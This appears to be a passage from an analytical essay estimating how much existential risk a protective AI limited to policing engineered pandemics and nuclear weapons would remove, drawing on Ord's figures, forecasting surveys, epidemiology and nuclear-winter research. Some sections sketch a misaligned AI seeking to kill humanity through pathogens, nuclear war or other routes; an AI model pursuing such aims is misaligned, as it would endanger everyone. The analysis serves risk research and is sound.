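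The people who answer these surveys are far from a random sample. According to figures quoted by a commenter on the tournament's announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. Selection can also continue inside organisations, because people with low estimates may leave while those with high estimates stay and recruit others.

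Superforecasters aren't neutral either. They earned the label on questions about the next two years or so. Expecting little to change often works well over so short a period, but it may work badly for new technologies.

A sample of worried people would still give the right share of total risk if they exaggerated every hazard equally. In the tournament, the experts' estimates of extinction risk were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear weapons, which could reflect a general difference in pessimism. For engineered pathogens, they were a hundred times as high, so general pessimism explains at most part of the gap. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophes, but anyone who does so must still choose between the two groups.

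### Critics of the high estimates

James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, thinks it greatly overestimates the risks from both AI and engineered pandemics. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of the risk from AI by 2120 as 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's. Fodor points out that people have long been wrongly predicting the end of the world, and that AI researchers have a poor record of predicting AI progress. He says an engineered pandemic could kill everyone only if a pathogen capable of that is biologically possible, someone is able and willing to make and release it, and both governments and medicine fail to stop it.

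Breaking an event into steps makes it harder to overlook difficulties, but it can also give answers that are too low. In 2015, as titotal recalls, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed that Trump had an even chance of surviving each of several stages. He probably erred by treating the stages as independent, since a candidate who survives one has a better chance of surviving the next. Fodor's steps may be connected too, because a group skilled enough to make such a pathogen would probably be better than most at defeating countermeasures. Fodor is also estimating the chance of extinction, which is harder to bring about than the wider range of catastrophes that Ord counts.

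The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk from AI by 2070 even lower, at 0.00002%. He has also argued that people exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. If the risk stays high, people who survive this century will probably suffer a catastrophe in a later one, so removing a fifth of this century's risk protects less of the future than it seems to. The benefit is enormous only if the risk soon becomes very low and stays low. This is a serious problem for a limited mandate, because the AI would leave the unlisted risks in place century after century.

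### How errors change the share

Ord warns that any of his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The technologies on the list make up 18% of his summed risk, and the table shows how that share shifts when different entries change by a factor of three.

| Entry changed | Share if divided by three | Share if multiplied by three |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 18% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 18% | 19% |
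| Unforeseen dangers | 20% | 13% |
| AI | 28% | 9% |
| Engineered pandemics | 7% | 39% |

The list's share of the risk changes most when the estimates for listed and unlisted risks are wrong in opposite directions. Ord's estimates add up to 3.4% for the listed risks and 15.6% for the unlisted ones. Tripling the first and dividing the second by three gives 10.3% and 5.2%, which raises the list's share to about 66%. Doing the opposite gives 1.1% and 47%, which lowers it to about 2%.

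Errors in the estimates for engineered pandemics and AI alone could move the share anywhere between 3% and 53%. The extremes given earlier may seem unlikely, since they require every entry to be wrong in the direction that moves the share furthest.

A factor of three is also small compared with the disagreement about pathogens. If we replace Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics with the superforecasters' 0.01%, which covers only extinction, the list's share of his summed risk falls below 1%.

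*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. The estimate for engineered pandemics adds even more uncertainty to the share of existential risk that the list would remove. On Ord's figures, a threefold error in the pandemic estimate would change that share more than a threefold error in the AI estimate, even though he thinks AI is three times as dangerous.

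## If the listed hazards were removed, how far would total risk fall?

Dividing the sum of the entries for engineered pandemics and nuclear war by the total gives their share of the risk. Removing both hazards would not necessarily cut total risk by that share, because people whom the AI saves from either one can still fall victim to something else. Blocking one hazard can also make the others more or less dangerous.

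### If the hazards are independent

The simplest assumption is that the hazards are independent, so that escaping one doesn't change the chance of escaping another. Humanity keeps its potential only if it survives all of them, so its chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the risks from the individual hazards, then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

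In Ord's table, the chance of survival is 0.9 for AI, 0.967 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, and 0.98 for other human-made dangers. It is 0.999 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 0.9999 each for natural pandemics and all other natural disasters. Multiplying these gives 0.822, so the total risk is 17.8%. Without the listed hazards, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, the product is 0.851 and the total risk is 14.9%. Removing them therefore lowers total risk by 2.9 percentage points, or 16% of the total.

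The two entries add up to 3.4 points, so half a point has gone missing. The reason is that in 14.9% of possible worlds some other hazard destroys humanity's potential anyway. Blocking a pandemic changes the outcome only in the remaining 85.1%, and 85.1% of 3.4 points is 2.9 points. In general:

fall in total risk = listed risk × (1 − unlisted risk)

A pessimist about the unlisted hazards should therefore expect less from removing the listed ones. If the unlisted risk were 50% and the listed risk stayed at 3.4%, removing the listed hazards would lower total risk by only 1.7 points, from 51.7% to 50%. That is 3.3% of the total risk, about half the 6.4% that the pessimist would get by dividing the listed risk by the sum of the two risks.

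The next table makes the same correction to the other published estimates.

| Estimate | Listed entries divided by stated total | Share removed if hazards are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 21% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 8% | 8% |
| Domain experts, extinction | 26% | 25% |
| 2008 survey, extinction | 16% | 13% |
| Superforecasters, global catastrophe | 53% | 50% |
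| Domain experts, global catastrophe | 55% | 48% |

Ord's row shows 18% instead of 16% because it uses his rounded total of 1 in 6. The correction hardly changes the figure for a superforecaster who puts the total risk of extinction at 1%. It lowers the experts' share of catastrophe risk by seven percentage points, because they think a catastrophe of some kind is fairly likely.

The share also shrinks over longer periods. As an illustration, if Ord's risks stayed the same in every century, the list would remove 16% of the risk over one century, 11% over five and 7% over ten. If the AI saved humanity from a pandemic in the first century, an unlisted hazard could still cause a catastrophe in the next nine. But the chance of getting through all ten centuries would rise from 14% to 20%. When the total risk is very high, removing a small share of it can make survival proportionally much more likely.

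### When the same world faces two catastrophes

Assuming that the hazards are independent is convenient, but nobody has shown that they are. At one extreme, if pandemics and nuclear wars struck only worlds that were doomed anyway, blocking them would not lower total risk at all. At the other, if no world ever faced two catastrophes, every pandemic or nuclear war that the AI prevented would save a world. Total risk would then fall by the full 3.4 points, from 19.0% to 15.6%, which is 18% of the total.

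Assuming independence, removing the listed hazards would cut total risk by 16%, which is close to the upper limit. If that assumption is wrong, the true reduction could be much smaller but only slightly larger.

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in individual patients. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, distinguish two kinds of case that an exposure causes. In an "excess" case, the person would have stayed healthy until the end of the study without the exposure. In a "redundant" case, the person would have developed the disease from another cause before the study ended. Removing the exposure delays the disease in a redundant case but doesn't change the final number of cases.

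Suppose an engineered virus would kill everyone in 2060, in a world where a misaligned AI would otherwise do so in 2080. Blocking the virus would delay extinction by 20 years but wouldn't lower the chance of extinction by 2120. The extra years could be very valuable if people used them to make AI safe, but then the assumption that AI would kill everyone in 2080 would be false.

Redundancy becomes more common when two causes share a component. In one of Gatto and Campbell's examples, each component is present in 40% of people. If the exposure requires one component to cause disease and a separate cause requires two others, 6.4% of exposed people have both complete causes. If the second cause instead requires the same component as the exposure plus one other, 16% have both.

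Existential hazards could share causes too. Hostility between great powers makes nuclear war more likely and might also tempt governments to deploy AI before it is safe. Weak institutions could fail to stop either a pandemic or a dangerous AI. Shared causes like these would cluster the risks together, but only strong clustering would greatly change the share of total risk that the list removes. As a rough illustration, suppose that half of all possible worlds are careful and face no risk, while the other half are careless and face twice the listed and unlisted risks from Ord's table. The list would then remove 14% of the total risk, compared with 16% if the risks were independent. If all the risk fell on one world in five, and the risks there were five times those in the table, the share would drop below 6%.

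The tournament's pessimists about AI tended to be pessimistic about the listed hazards too, so someone unsure whether to believe the pessimists or the optimists should treat the hazards as somewhat linked. If the pessimists are right about pandemics, they are more likely to be right about AI as well.

### Why the size of the other risks matters

Multiplying chances of survival also means that the benefit of removing a hazard rises faster than the hazard's probability. Suppose two independent hazards carry risks of 90% and 10%, which give a total risk of 91%. Removing the smaller hazard lowers the total by one point, to 90%. Removing the larger one, which is nine times as likely, lowers the total by 81 points, to 10%.

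Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people understand this. They asked online participants in the United States to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on preventing three independent disasters. For each disaster, participants saw its probability and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. They had to divide the money to minimise the chance that any of the three occurred.

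In one of the paper's examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and a rival project would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project does more good, even though it adds only five percentage points and the second adds 40. The first multiplies the chance of surviving both catastrophes by 2.25, to 3.6%, while the second doubles it, to 3.2%.

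The best way to divide the money depends on the chance of surviving each disaster divided by how much a given sum would add to that chance. The disaster with the lowest ratio should get money first. Spending raises its ratio, and once that equals the next-lowest ratio, the two disasters should share the money. A disaster should therefore get more money if its risk is cheap to reduce or if people are unlikely to survive it.

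Elga and colleagues analysed answers from 2,072 participants, who gave more to disasters whose risk money could easily reduce, but not enough to those that humanity was unlikely to survive. They also spread the budget too evenly. Describing the problem in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help. Neither did telling participants how many times larger each chance of survival would become if they spent the whole budget on it.

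The study recommends giving decision-makers complete plans to compare, each with an estimate of how much it would reduce total existential risk. By that advice, someone choosing a protective AI's mandate should compare whole lists of policed technologies by how much each would lower that total. Judging each technology separately invites the mistake the participants made. Those participants were members of the public, however, and the researchers would like to repeat the test with policymakers. The study also assumed that every extra dollar buys the same reduction in risk, which is rarely true.

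The effect depends on how large the risks are. In an online discussion of the experiment, a commenter pointed out that humanity's initial chance of survival in one of the sample problems was only 0.08%. When all the risks are small, adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer. Elga agreed and noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The precipice*. By Elga's calculation, a small improvement to a 90% chance of survival is worth 10% more than the same improvement to a 99% chance.

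With Ord's figures, the difference between AI and engineered pandemics is smaller still. Cutting his estimate for AI by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.91 points, and cutting his estimate for engineered pandemics by one point lowers it by 0.85. Ord allows for a threefold error in each figure, which is far larger than this 7% gap, so for anyone who accepts his table, the estimates matter much more than the method of combining them.

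### Shares that add up to more than 100%

The share of risk removed is similar to the attributable fraction in medicine. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines this fraction as the risk of disease in the whole population minus the risk among people without the exposure, divided by the risk in the whole population. Replacing "disease" with "existential catastrophe" and "the exposure" with "the listed hazards" gives the formula for the share removed.

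Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) explains why such fractions can't be added together. It imagines five people who died after exposure to different mixtures of hepatitis C, smoking and alcohol. Removing either hepatitis C or smoking would have prevented 60% of the deaths, and removing both would have prevented 80%. Adding the two separate figures gives an impossible 120% because it counts some people twice. These people needed both exposures to reach a fatal level of damage, so removing either one would have saved them.

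Real diseases show the same pattern. According to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, the fractions for ischaemic heart disease add up to almost 270%. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the fractions of oesophageal cancer deaths attributed to five risk factors add up to 115.8%. When the researchers reapportioned those deaths, they assigned 42% to the five factors acting separately, 33% to combinations of them and 25% to other causes. The sum of the fractions has no upper limit. *The causal pie model* repeats the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's example of a lamp, which needs a bulb, wiring, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so together they account for 500%.

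If existential hazards are independent, the shares of total risk removed by eliminating each one alone add up to less than 100%. For the hazards in Ord's table, the shares are 51% for AI, 16% each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, 9% for other human-made dangers and about 1.5% for everything else, or about 94% in total. The other 6% comes from cases where two or more catastrophes would occur, so removing only one hazard would not help.

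The reductions in total risk from removing each hazard alone add up to less than 100% when each hazard can destroy humanity's potential by itself, and can add up to more than 100% when a catastrophe needs several things to go wrong together. Most published estimates list each hazard separately, as if every catastrophe had one cause. This works better for an asteroid than for a virus that an AI designed, a terrorist group released and a weakened government failed to contain.

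Levine also warns that defining a risk factor more broadly raises the fraction attributed to it without improving understanding of the cause. Anyone who counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could attribute 100% of cases to it. Likewise, a list that named "dangerous biology" instead of engineered pathogens would seem to cover more risk, even if nobody knew how to police the broader category.

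The fraction of existential risk removed has no clear meaning until someone specifies how they will remove the exposure. Better diets and exercise would reduce obesity, and so would widespread liposuction, but their effects on deaths would be very different. Similarly, a protective AI could prevent engineered pandemics by screening the DNA that laboratories order, or by closing the laboratories. Closing them would also stop vaccine research and leave people more exposed to natural diseases, so total risk would fall by a different amount even though both methods remove the same listed hazard.

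### Catastrophes that belong under two headings

In *Combination existential risks*, Brennan (2019) gives the example of a misaligned AI that hires a laboratory to make a pandemic. A forecaster could count this under AI, engineered pandemics or both.

If a forecaster counts the same risk under both engineered pandemics and AI, the total is too high, but the list's share of it hardly changes. Suppose one percentage point of Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics also appears in his 10% for AI. The sum of his entries should then be 18% instead of 19%, and the list's share of that sum would rise from 18% to 19%.

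Counting such catastrophes only under AI matters far more, because the list would then cover some of the AI entry as well as its own two. The tournament's forecasters had such cases in mind, although they also suggested methods other than bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Hadshar also lists nanobots, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that Ord doesn't define unaligned AI precisely, so his estimate could include similar cases.

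Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI risk depends on the two listed technologies. If, hypothetically, three of Ord's ten percentage points of AI risk depended on them, and blocking them removed all three, total risk would fall from 17.8% to 12.1%. The share removed would be 32%, twice the earlier figure.

### Would the AI find another way?

That calculation assumes that an AI without a virus or a bomb would give up, but an AI that wanted people out of its way could still try the other methods the forecasters suggested. The table shows how the share changes if three of Ord's ten percentage points for AI depend on listed weapons and the AI sometimes succeeds by another route.

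| How often the AI succeeds by another route | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| Half the time | 24% |
| Nine times in ten | 18% |
| Always | 16% |

The most realistic row depends on how capable the AI is. Designing a new kind of weapon and building it in secret is much harder than copying a known pathogen or provoking a war fought with existing bombs. A moderately capable AI might manage only the easier methods, and blocking them could stop it or delay it until someone noticed. Hadshar reports that some forecasters thought killing everyone would be a huge logistical challenge even for an advanced AI. Removing two of the most lethal tools would make it harder still.

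A vastly more capable AI would have many more options, and other forecasters argued that it might need to succeed only once. Policing two technologies would probably remove very little of the risk from such an AI. The list therefore protects most against AI systems that are dangerous but still limited, although much of the concern about extinction is about vastly more capable systems.

Accidents are different, because nobody would look for another way to cause one. If an AI system misread a radar signal and set off a nuclear war, blocking the launch would remove the danger completely. The same goes for an AI that helped a careless researcher make a pathogen by mistake. The more of the overlap that comes from accidents, the closer the share will be to 32%.

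### How a survivable disaster can raise other risks

So far, a nuclear war or pandemic has counted only if it destroys humanity's potential directly. A smaller disaster could still make a later catastrophe more likely. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord calls anything that indirectly raises existential risk a risk factor. He measures it by asking how far total existential risk would fall if he could remove it.

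Toby Ord's main example of a factor that raises existential risk is war between great powers. He thinks that removing all chance of one would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, an absolute reduction of 1 in 60, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That reduction is about 17 times his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war itself. He also points out that the effects of removing different sources of risk don't add up to the total, since removing one does less if another is already gone.

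Ord is sceptical of one popular version of this idea, in which two unrelated disasters coincide. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Even a strong link between them may add little to total risk. If extreme climate change had a 1 in 20 chance of occurring, and would make a natural pandemic ten times as likely to end humanity's prospects, the total would rise by less than 1 in 20,000, starting from Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suspected that people overrate such stories because extra details make them more vivid, even though each detail makes them less likely.

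A risk factor matters more when it affects the largest risks. Ord suggests that the strain climate change puts on governments might raise the risks from AI or engineered pandemics by about a tenth. A tenth of his estimate for AI is one percentage point, which is ten times his estimate for climate change as a direct threat. He offers these numbers as a sketch and notes that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk take such indirect effects more seriously than he does.

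*A critique of The Precipice* also mentions nuclear war as a possible risk factor, since an exchange that most people survived could leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. If such a catastrophe doubled the unlisted risk that followed it, from about 15% to about 30%, it would add 0.6 percentage points to total risk, about seven times the direct reduction from removing nuclear war in Ord's table. Also counting the same effect for engineered pandemics, which superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance, would raise the share of total risk removed from 16% to about 20%.

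The doubling is a guess, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A war that destroyed chip factories might delay dangerous AI by decades, and survivors might take existential risk much more seriously than people do now. But they might also be poorer and more desperate, with hostile governments that refused to cooperate.

Policing nuclear weapons could also make conventional war more likely. If fear of a nuclear exchange now restrains the great powers, an AI that made the weapons useless would remove that restraint. On Ord's figures, a 5% rise in the risk from great-power war would cancel the whole direct benefit of removing nuclear war. An AI that also stopped invasions would avoid this problem, but the short list does not include invasions.

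Blocking the listed hazards would have a more reliable side benefit, which is to free people and governments to work on other dangers. Ord argues that if climate change stopped being a problem, the people who now work on it could turn to something else, and governments could use their limited willingness to cooperate on other dangers. People who work on arms control and biosecurity should also be able to switch, since their skills would be useful against many unlisted risks.

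### Switching to weapons that are not on the list

Hostile people can look for substitutes just as an AI can. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible may turn to an unlisted weapon if it can't make a virus. A state that loses its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to develop a different one. Levine notes that an attributable fraction equals the preventable share of a disease only if removing one exposure leaves the others unchanged, and substitution violates that condition.

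Suppose deliberate attacks account for half of the listed risk, and half of the attackers would succeed with something not on the list. Removing the listed hazards would then eliminate only three-quarters of the listed risk, or about 12% of Ord's total instead of 16%. If every attacker switched successfully, the reduction would be 8%, all of it from preventing accidents and unplanned wars.

Switching to an unlisted weapon is probably difficult at the moment, because few known weapons could kill a large part of humanity and the list already names the main ones. Ord is also somewhat reassured that people rarely attempt mass murder on that scale, even where little seems to stop them. But he warns that this record would become a poor guide if a hundred times as many people had the tools to do it.

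New technology would make substitution easier by giving attackers more weapons to choose from. The ban itself would also encourage governments and terrorists to invest in whatever the list left out. Under a limited mandate, the protective AI would have to let them, even if it could see what they were building.

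## How likely are engineered pandemics and nuclear war to end humanity's prospects?

The calculations so far take the estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics as given. Each estimate is really the product of three chances:

risk from a hazard = chance that it happens × chance that it then kills a large part of humanity × chance that humanity then dies out or never recovers

Two people can reach very different estimates of the total risk while disagreeing about only one step, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how much damage it would do. History offers some guidance on how likely nuclear war is, and climate scientists have studied its effects for more than 40 years. There is little evidence on any of the steps for engineered pandemics.

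### The chance of a nuclear war

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues ran the largest survey so far of experts on nuclear risk. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, and the median superforecaster said 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

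The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but experts gave such fighting only a 5% chance. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. They spread the risk fairly evenly across five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

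In 2005, 79 security specialists gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, since it implied an 80% chance of no attack.

The survey answers are also inconsistent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In the later survey, a panel of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that they would kill about 10 million people by 2045. Five extra years can't explain the difference, so changing the panel or the question can apparently shift the estimate by about a factor of two.

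Forecasters can disagree far more about narrower questions. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

Governments could remove some of this risk without a protective AI. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would halve the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. Superforecasters expected a 42% cut. But experts gave the network only a 15% chance of adoption, so most of the risk would probably remain for the AI to remove.

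### Soot and famine

In *The Precipice*, Ord expects the bombs themselves to kill tens or even hundreds of millions of people in an all-out nuclear war. Much larger death tolls depend on nuclear winter. If soot from burning cities stayed in the lower atmosphere, rain and settling would clear it fairly quickly. If intense fires lifted it into the stratosphere, above the weather, it could stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground enough to ruin harvests.

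In a 2022 study, researchers led by Lili Xia at Rutgers University estimated the soot from six hypothetical nuclear wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. They then used a climate model to calculate the effect on the main crops, according to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*. In the largest war, 150 million tonnes of soot would cut global calorie production by up to 90%. More than 5 billion people, or about 63% of humanity, would starve, according to Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict would wipe out 63%*.

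A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) contrast this estimate with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect the fires to produce and spread much less soot.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike makes less sense if the smoke would cause famine in the attacker's country too. He adds that the scientists who first warned of nuclear winter weren't politically neutral either. Knowing each side's motives doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise.

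In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, a National Academies committee largely declined to take sides. It found the emissions from burning cities highly uncertain, with more uncertainty added at every later step, from the height of the smoke to the behaviour of governments and food markets. It also thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, which some earlier studies had assumed. A United Nations panel expects to publish its assessment in 2027.

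In a newer simulation of a regional nuclear war at the border between Ukraine and Russia, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The effects last about six years (University of Exeter, *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*). Damage to the ozone layer would kill far fewer people than hunger. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that this damage would cause no more than 75,000 extra deaths in the century after a war between India and Pakistan.

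The risk of global catastrophe depends heavily on who is right about soot. Without a severe nuclear winter, a war in Korea or South Asia might kill tens of millions of people and still fall far short of the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. On Xia's figures, a war between India and Pakistan alone could pass that threshold. If the sceptics are right, the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe may be too high, and halving it would lower the list's share of catastrophe risk from 53% to 40%.

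### Why few analysts expect nuclear war to cause extinction

Even in the worst famine estimate, in which 5 billion people starve, 3 billion would remain, which is 600,000 times the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Ord repeated in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. He added that nobody has a solid story of how such a war would permanently end civilisation.

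The tournament's forecasters were a little less confident. Superforecasters' medians imply that one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would cause extinction, and the nuclear experts' medians imply about one in 15. Combining Ord's 0.1% estimate with the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe implies that one in 40 would end humanity's prospects, including by permanent collapse.

Ord's reassurance covers only current arsenals. He thought in 2024 that stockpiles would probably start to grow again, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was about to expire. It expired on 5 February 2026. Stockpiles could grow a great deal, since the world has about 12,500 warheads now and had more than 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s. Ord also pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45%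 of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He concluded that nuclear risk had risen, but not by enough to change his rough estimate of 1 in 1,000.

Fallout could weaken the argument that remote places would be safe. In the Exeter simulation, around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually settles in the Southern Hemisphere, where many likely refuges are. It would be spread very thinly by then, so it seems much more likely to raise disease rates among survivors than to kill them all.

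### Three ways to estimate the risk from pathogens

Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, but no engineered pathogen has come close to killing a large part of humanity, so researchers have to estimate the risk from engineered pandemics indirectly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried three methods in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" starts with a 2008 conference survey's estimate of a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The paper describes this estimate as highly subjective, so it turns to methods that rely less on opinion.

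The second method starts with research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. An earlier assessment put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed the United States does a quarter of the relevant work. That gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% worldwide. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe.

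The third method extends the record of past violence. In attacks with biological and chemical weapons, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely. If that pattern holds all the way up, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is:

(5 billion)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

With one biological attack a year, and a 10% chance that more than 5 billion deaths would lead to extinction, the extinction risk is about 0.00014% a year. The same calculation for wars, where very high death tolls are somewhat more common, assumes that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that kill more than 5 billion people.

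The table converts their yearly figures to a century.

| Method | Existential risk over about a century |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 2% |
| Accidents and misuse in research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Pattern of past attacks | 0.014% |
| Pattern of past wars | 0.005% |

The survey result is close to Ord's 3.3%. The patterns of past attacks and wars together give about 0.02%, which is close to the superforecasters' 0.01%. The highest figure in the table is more than 10,000 times the lowest.

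The more objective methods still rest on guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be very conservative. Extrapolation results also depend heavily on which attacks go into the data and where the extrapolated line stops. When titotal extended the record of all terrorism, the chance of extinction over 50 years was 3 in a billion, whereas this version gives about 70 in a million.

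Their second method can also show what share of research-related pandemics would have to end humanity's prospects to match a given risk estimate. The top of its range is about 0.8 expected pandemics per century. At that rate, about one in 24 would have to end humanity's prospects to match Ord's 1 in 30, but only one in 8,000 to match the superforecasters' figure. At the bottom of the range, the chance of any such pandemic in a century is 1.6%, which is lower than Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe. Ord's figure therefore makes sense only if future biology is considerably more dangerous than the research in that assessment.

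### The case for 1 in 30

That is what Ord expects, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their conservative methods leave out the main source of future risk. The record of past attacks comes from a time when very few people could make a dangerous organism. If making one keeps getting cheaper and requiring less skill, many more people will be able to do it, and a few of them may want to kill everyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons for that purpose.

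Natural diseases may also be a poor guide to what is possible. Natural selection favors germs that spread, and killing hosts often hinders spread, so natural pathogens rarely approach the worst that biology allows. People designing a weapon don't have to limit its lethality in this way. No known disease combines extreme lethality, worldwide spread and resistance to treatment, but different diseases have come close to each of these extremes. Introduced diseases have nearly wiped out whole peoples, killing 98% of the Western Abenaki in North America, for example.

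At least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the last century, and the Soviet Union's continued until 1992, long after the treaty banning such weapons. Ord also worries about accidents. In his 2024 talk, he said that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, and that risky research had carried on much as before.

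In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, synthetic cells whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the group feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If the bacteria also killed crops and wildlife, that would weaken the usual argument that isolated communities would survive.

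### The case for 0.01%

To reduce 8 billion people to below the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000, a pathogen would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive. A disease that infected everyone on Earth and killed 98% of them would leave 160 million survivors. To cause extinction, a pathogen would also have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and withstand every countermeasure.

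The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, and only one of them, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, with five deaths. According to Williams, many forecasters in the tournament argued that biological weapons have little military value because nobody can aim them. A state has cheaper ways to kill its enemies that don't threaten its own people.

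Defences are improving too. Several teams had a Covid vaccine ready within a year, though experts had expected it to take at least a couple of years. Ord is also enthusiastic about sequencing all the genetic material in waste water, which could reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms, and about cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. These measures work against unknown pathogens. If governments adopt them widely, the risk from pandemics will fall before a protective AI does anything, so policing the listed technologies will remove less risk.

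Ord's talk also gives reasons to doubt that governments will. He had expected humanity to unite against a clear threat, but cooperation during Covid lasted only a few months before breaking down along political lines. Spending on defence against future pandemics was then disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

### Where the factor of 300 comes from

Ord's estimate is higher than the superforecasters' partly because he counts permanent collapse as well as extinction and looks 20 years further ahead. If 5% of pandemic catastrophes short of extinction led to permanent collapse, the superforecasters' figure would rise from 0.01% to about 0.05%. The longer period might raise it by another 30%. Together, these differences would explain a factor of roughly six, leaving a factor of about 50 that they don't explain.

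The biorisk experts and superforecasters disagree mainly about how likely an engineered pandemic that kills more than 10% of humanity is to cause extinction. The experts' medians imply a one in three chance, and the superforecasters' imply one in 80. Ord must also think such a pandemic is more likely to happen than the experts do. Even if one in three ended humanity's prospects, his estimate would require about a 10% chance of having one, more than three times the experts' figure.

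The right estimate probably depends largely on who would make the pathogen. A laboratory accident or a battlefield weapon could kill hundreds of millions of people, but nobody would have designed the pathogen to kill everyone, so one in 80 seems high enough. If the typical catastrophe instead comes from a skilled group that wants everyone dead and has tools that don't yet exist, one in three is easier to believe. Some groups have had the motive and some states have had the skill, but there is no recorded case of both together.

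### What AI adds to biological risk

AI could give people who want to cause a pandemic some of the skill they would need. Ord said in 2024 that language models, the systems behind chatbots, were speeding up an existing trend of complex techniques becoming available to less skilled people. He did not see this as a new kind of danger, and he thought the evidence on pandemic risk was mixed overall.

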